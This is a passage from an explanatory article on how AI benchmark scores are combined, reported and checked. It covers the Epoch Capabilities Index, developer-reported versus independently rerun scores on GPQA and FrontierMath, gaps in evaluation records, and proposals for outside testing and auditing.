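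Reweighting also takes a lot of data, around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 models were enough if the researchers chose the best group afterwards, but they found no way to identify it in advance. Gutierrez and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who already has a trustworthy ranking of models for a job has less need of a benchmark. The weights would be most useful for judging new models without asking the users again.

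### Why combined scores track progress

The near-chance result for equal weights comes from comparing large models with each other. Across a wider range of models, benchmark scores rise together, and they do so more closely after every model has had the same training for the test. A combined measure can therefore be quite informative about broad progress, and it can remain so after any one benchmark saturates.

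The best-known combined measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. It can't use a simple average because most models have taken only some of the tests. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, 179 models and 38 benchmarks had only 1,324 scores between them, about a fifth of the possible number. The index instead assumes that

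expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which sets how fast scores rise around that difficulty. The formula resembles Arena's, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, as an example:

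| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. It can compare two models that have no tests in common by using other models that took several tests. Suppose model A scored 50% on test X, model B scored 50% on test Y, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. A third model, C, scored 80% on X and 50% on Y. A 50% score means that a model's capability equals the test's difficulty. A's capability therefore equals X's difficulty, and B's and C's equal Y's. C's 80% score on X means that it is 13.9 points above X's difficulty, so Y is 13.9 points harder than X, and B is 13.9 points more capable than A.

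The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and reports other models relative to them, with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information.

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities, but their capability estimate predicts METR's time horizon well. They fitted a line between the two on about 60% of the models with both figures and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond scores alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The best models' estimated capability also rose in a nearly straight line over time, although the formula doesn't use dates.

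### Why a good ranking says little about one job

A time horizon is itself a test result, mostly on software tasks, so predicting it isn't the same as predicting how well a model will do a job. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models still couldn't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they wrote some code in minutes that would take a person hours.

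In the terms of the formula, a job has a difficulty and a slope of its own, and the index doesn't contain them. Take two models with an ECI of 166 and 169, and a job with a slope of 0.2:

| Difficulty of the job | Success at ECI 166 | Success at ECI 169 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 96% | 98% |
| 180 | 6% | 10% |

The ranking is correct in both rows, but a company could give the easier job to a model and would have to keep a person on the harder one. The company can find out which row applies only by testing the models on the job or on something very similar.

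The ranking can also be wrong for a particular job, because a model may be unusually good or bad at that type of work. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its field.

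Two overall rankings would have misled a company choosing a model to write code. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on a version of the index built only from software benchmarks. Kan and colleagues report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx in November but was bad at software engineering.

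## Who ran the test, and can anyone check the result?

The job tests at Epoch AI are unusual because an outsider chose the tasks, ran the models and published every result. The company releasing a model does all three for most of the scores in its launch announcement.

### How developers use benchmarks before release

Developers repeatedly test unfinished versions of a model on many benchmarks and change the training when they are unhappy with a score. Google and Meta chose the training text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly this way. By launch, a company has far more results than it needs, and it publishes some of them.

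*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) examined how companies made these choices in several announcements. OpenAI's post on GPT-4o covered only six of the ten benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 Opus, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four. The post also compared GPT-4o's MMLU score with written reasoning, 88.7%, to rivals' scores without it. Under the rivals' method, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed in a caption that GPT-4o had used written reasoning. Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's figures from a year earlier, although the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores.

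Companies have also changed their methods between releases. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks from o3-mini onward and averaged the results of four attempts. Anthropic ran 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4. Anthropic later turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6 and averaged the results of 25 attempts, then went back to five for Opus 4.7. The missing tasks alone could change a score, since a model that passes 80% of 477 tasks would score between 76% and 81% on all 500, depending on the other 23.

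Repeated testing during development biases a score even when the company reports it honestly. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model that are equally able in general, but their scores on one benchmark vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points because some happen to suit its questions better. If the developer releases the version with the highest score, that score will be about 2.8 points too high on average (1.87 × 1.5, the same arithmetic as for private versions on Arena). The released version's score on a second benchmark would not have this bias if nobody looked at that benchmark until the version had been chosen.

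A developer may use one benchmark to choose between versions of a model and not use another, then report both scores as percentages in the same table. Only the developer knows which benchmark guided its choices. Other people couldn't find out by searching the training data, because choosing between versions doesn't add test questions to the data. OpenAI has said that it didn't use FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. A developer could help by publishing the full list of benchmarks it consulted during training.

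### Epoch AI's check on GPQA

Outsiders can at least rerun a public benchmark on the released model. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond with eight models from 2023 to 2025, taking the best model it had tested from each developer. It then calculated

z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / Epoch AI's standard error

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would have counted as a significant difference.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | z |
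|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −1.00 |

None of the differences is significant. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used an outside tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare, and found no sign that developers had raised their scores by taking a majority vote over many attempts.

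This is good evidence against large exaggerations on GPQA but weak evidence against small ones. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a gap has to exceed 5.3 points to count as significant, so the test would detect a developer's adding 3 points only about one time in five. The standard errors also seem too wide for this comparison, because they include the luck of which questions are in the benchmark, and the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions. Using the Olmo 3 developers' figure for variation between runs on GPQA, about 1.5 points, would make the test stricter, but Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 2.8 points would still be within what two single runs could produce.

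Six of the seven scores that developers published are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, six or more would be higher about one time in 16. Developers may get slightly higher scores because they know which prompts and settings suit their models.

When an independent test agrees with a developer's score, it shows that the developer reported the score accurately, but not that the score is a fair measure of the model. A model that has memorized GPQA questions will do just as well when Epoch AI runs the test. So will a model that was trained on similar questions, or one that its developer picked from 20 versions because it did best on these questions.

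The check also covers an easy case, since GPQA is a public multiple-choice test that anyone can grade. xAI's GPQA score for Grok 4 was within half a point of Epoch AI's. But the USAMO is a contest that requires written proofs, and xAI graded Grok 4's answers itself. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* says xAI did this "without much transparency" and that the practice is common.

### When the figures differ

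The best-known disagreement concerns OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rivals solved about 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that in April 2025 Epoch AI published a result of about 10% for the version OpenAI had released by then.

Chance can't explain the 15-point gap. OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, so the standard error of the difference is under 4 points. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, or that the different problems might have caused the gap. ARC Prize had tested o3 before its release. In a post quoted by BusinessGhana, it wrote that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

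OpenAI had partly disclosed this. Its chief research officer said at the launch that the figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the announcement included a second, much lower score. But the 25% that made the news came from a model and setup that customers never got, much like Meta's second place on Arena.

A developer can also choose which of an outsider's results to emphasize. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two ARC-AGI-3 scores, and OpenAI put only the higher one, 99.9%, in the opening of its launch announcement.

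Outside testers disagree with each other too, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a developer was dishonest. Three organizations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9%. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project to store test results in a common format, reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public test suite, and compared the results with the official ones question by question. On one benchmark, no comparison was possible because a change in how the software ordered the data had produced a different set of questions, even though the rerun followed the official recipe.

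### What test records leave out

Finding the cause of such a mismatch requires both testers' settings, which public records rarely contain. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited 101,955 results for the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI testing. The results covered 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of those combinations lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test.

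| Setting | Combinations without it |
|---|---|
| Maximum length of the model's output | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Plan for the test (agent benchmarks only) | 100% |
| Limits on the test (agent benchmarks only) | 100% |

This is a minimal standard, since it doesn't cover the hardware or the random seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices. In 180 cases, a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

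The audit covers only one collection of records, so a setting missing there may still appear in the original paper. The collection is also missing some results. It lists FrontierMath among the benchmarks on which only the developer has reported a score for GPT-5, although Epoch AI has also tested GPT-5 on it. The 96.5% therefore probably overestimates what testers never published anywhere. It is a fairer measure of what readers will find on a leaderboard.

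The project's live page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now gives the figure as 78% for 134,652 combinations. It could have fallen to that level without anyone's habits improving, if all the original records are still there and still incomplete, and about a third of the new ones are complete.

Only 1.8% of the model and benchmark pairs in the audit had scores from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues could compare scores between organizations in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 of them. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of those differences may be noise, especially on small benchmarks. Results that come only from the developer were most common on agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This is a concern because the setup affects scores on agent benchmarks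 more than on most others.

An agent test score can also depend on how the tester counts runs that crash. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular software repositories for training and testing models and found that none report how many runs failed. Suppose a tester starts 100 runs, ten of them crash, and the model passes 54 of the other 90. The score is 60% if the tester drops the crashed runs and 54% if the tester counts them as failures, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which method the tester used.

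### Independent in what way?

A tester can be independent of a developer in one respect and depend on it in another.

| What the developer may control | The risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The tester may want to keep a customer happy | OpenAI funded FrontierMath |
| The questions | The developer can train on them or use them to choose between versions | OpenAI has most of FrontierMath's problems and solutions |
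| Access to the model | The tester may get a different version from the public, or lose access next time | Arena lets developers try private versions and withdraw them |
| Publication | Bad news may come out late, softened or not at all | OpenAI had a right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol |

FrontierMath raises nearly all of these problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the statements and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the score, but it can't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement the next month. Even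 then, it didn't explain who owned the problems or could see them.

The Decoder, citing a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that many of the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems still didn't know this after o3 was announced, and that most had expected only Epoch AI to use their work.

Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part. It also set out to finish a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions. It disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material. That agreement offers some protection, but it wouldn't obviously stop OpenAI from using the problems to compare versions of a model, and Epoch AI has no means of enforcing it.

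The holdout provides a way to test whether access helps. If OpenAI's models had learned from the solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the rest. Epoch AI has published this comparison for two models, GPT-5.2 Pro in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.4 Pro in a later Epoch AI post:

| Model and tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
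|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 problems | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which is hard to explain if OpenAI cheated. On Tiers 1–3, they did worse on the unseen problems. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences significant, but with only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the 95% margin on its 10-point gap there is about 15 points either way. That result is consistent with a 20-point advantage on the problems OpenAI had seen, or with no advantage.

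The held-out problems may also be easier or harder than the others, and all three comparisons predate the corrections of June 2026. Epoch AI could measure any difference in difficulty by running other companies' models on the same two groups. Those companies have never had the solutions, so any gap in their models' scores must come from the problems themselves, and Epoch AI could subtract it from the gap in OpenAI's scores. Despite OpenAI's access, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts of the benchmark when the corrected version came out.

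### Would outside testing be worth its cost?

Under one proposal, outside testers would produce the benchmark scores published at a model's launch, instead of the developer. At least a week before release, a company would give a tester access to the model and a list of the benchmarks it wanted run. The tester would run them by a standard method and commit in advance to publishing the results on launch day. If the company preferred its own harness, the tester would run the benchmarks with both methods and report both sets of results. The testers would be nonprofits funded by several companies, governments and donors, and no company would have a seat on their boards.

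This would remove much of the trouble with mismatched settings, and committing to publication would stop a company from dropping a benchmark after seeing a bad result. The company would still choose the list, though, and could run everything privately first. Outside testing also doesn't stop a developer from training a model for a known benchmark. Supporters of outside testing point to Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars in Europe since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later. However, a carmaker can also design a car around a known crash test.

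Outside testing can be expensive. A thorough run of agent benchmarks can cost more than $100,000, which is a small expense for a leading developer but prohibitive for a university group. A week's delay for testing also matters to companies racing each other to release. Outside testers may get worse results from a model than its developer would, as happened when faulty serving software broke most of Kimi K2's tool calls. Someone would also have to confirm that the tested model is the one on sale, and private benchmark questions would pass through the developer's servers during the test.

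Full outside testing therefore makes most sense for the largest companies' headline agent scores, because setup affects these most and few outsiders can afford to repeat the tests. For other scores, better records would provide much of the same benefit at little cost. Evaluators can publish their settings even when they keep the questions secret. Epoch AI, for example, keeps nearly all of FrontierMath's problems private but publishes the prompt, the million-token limit, the time allowed for each tool call, the code it uses, and full logs for the public problems.

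### What US guidance and the new auditors cover

US federal guidance does not require companies to do any of this. NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing, announced in January 2026, covers how to run tests and report scores, but it is voluntary.

The commitments of December 2026 come with deadlines. They follow an accord that six companies signed with the White House in September, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to do:

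| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

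The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no date for the auditors to finish. Avani Desai (2026), who heads the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigor. The objection is sound, even though Schellman sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules. For example, an auditor who helped design a company's controls shouldn't judge them.

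None of the five commitments mentions benchmark scores. Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's safeguards work. Duball reports that the internal controls include monitoring what models are capable of, so an auditor might well examine the tests a company uses to decide whether a model is dangerous. That reasoning doesn't extend to a mathematics or coding score in a launch announcement. A company could meet every deadline on the list without letting an outsider rerun any benchmark.
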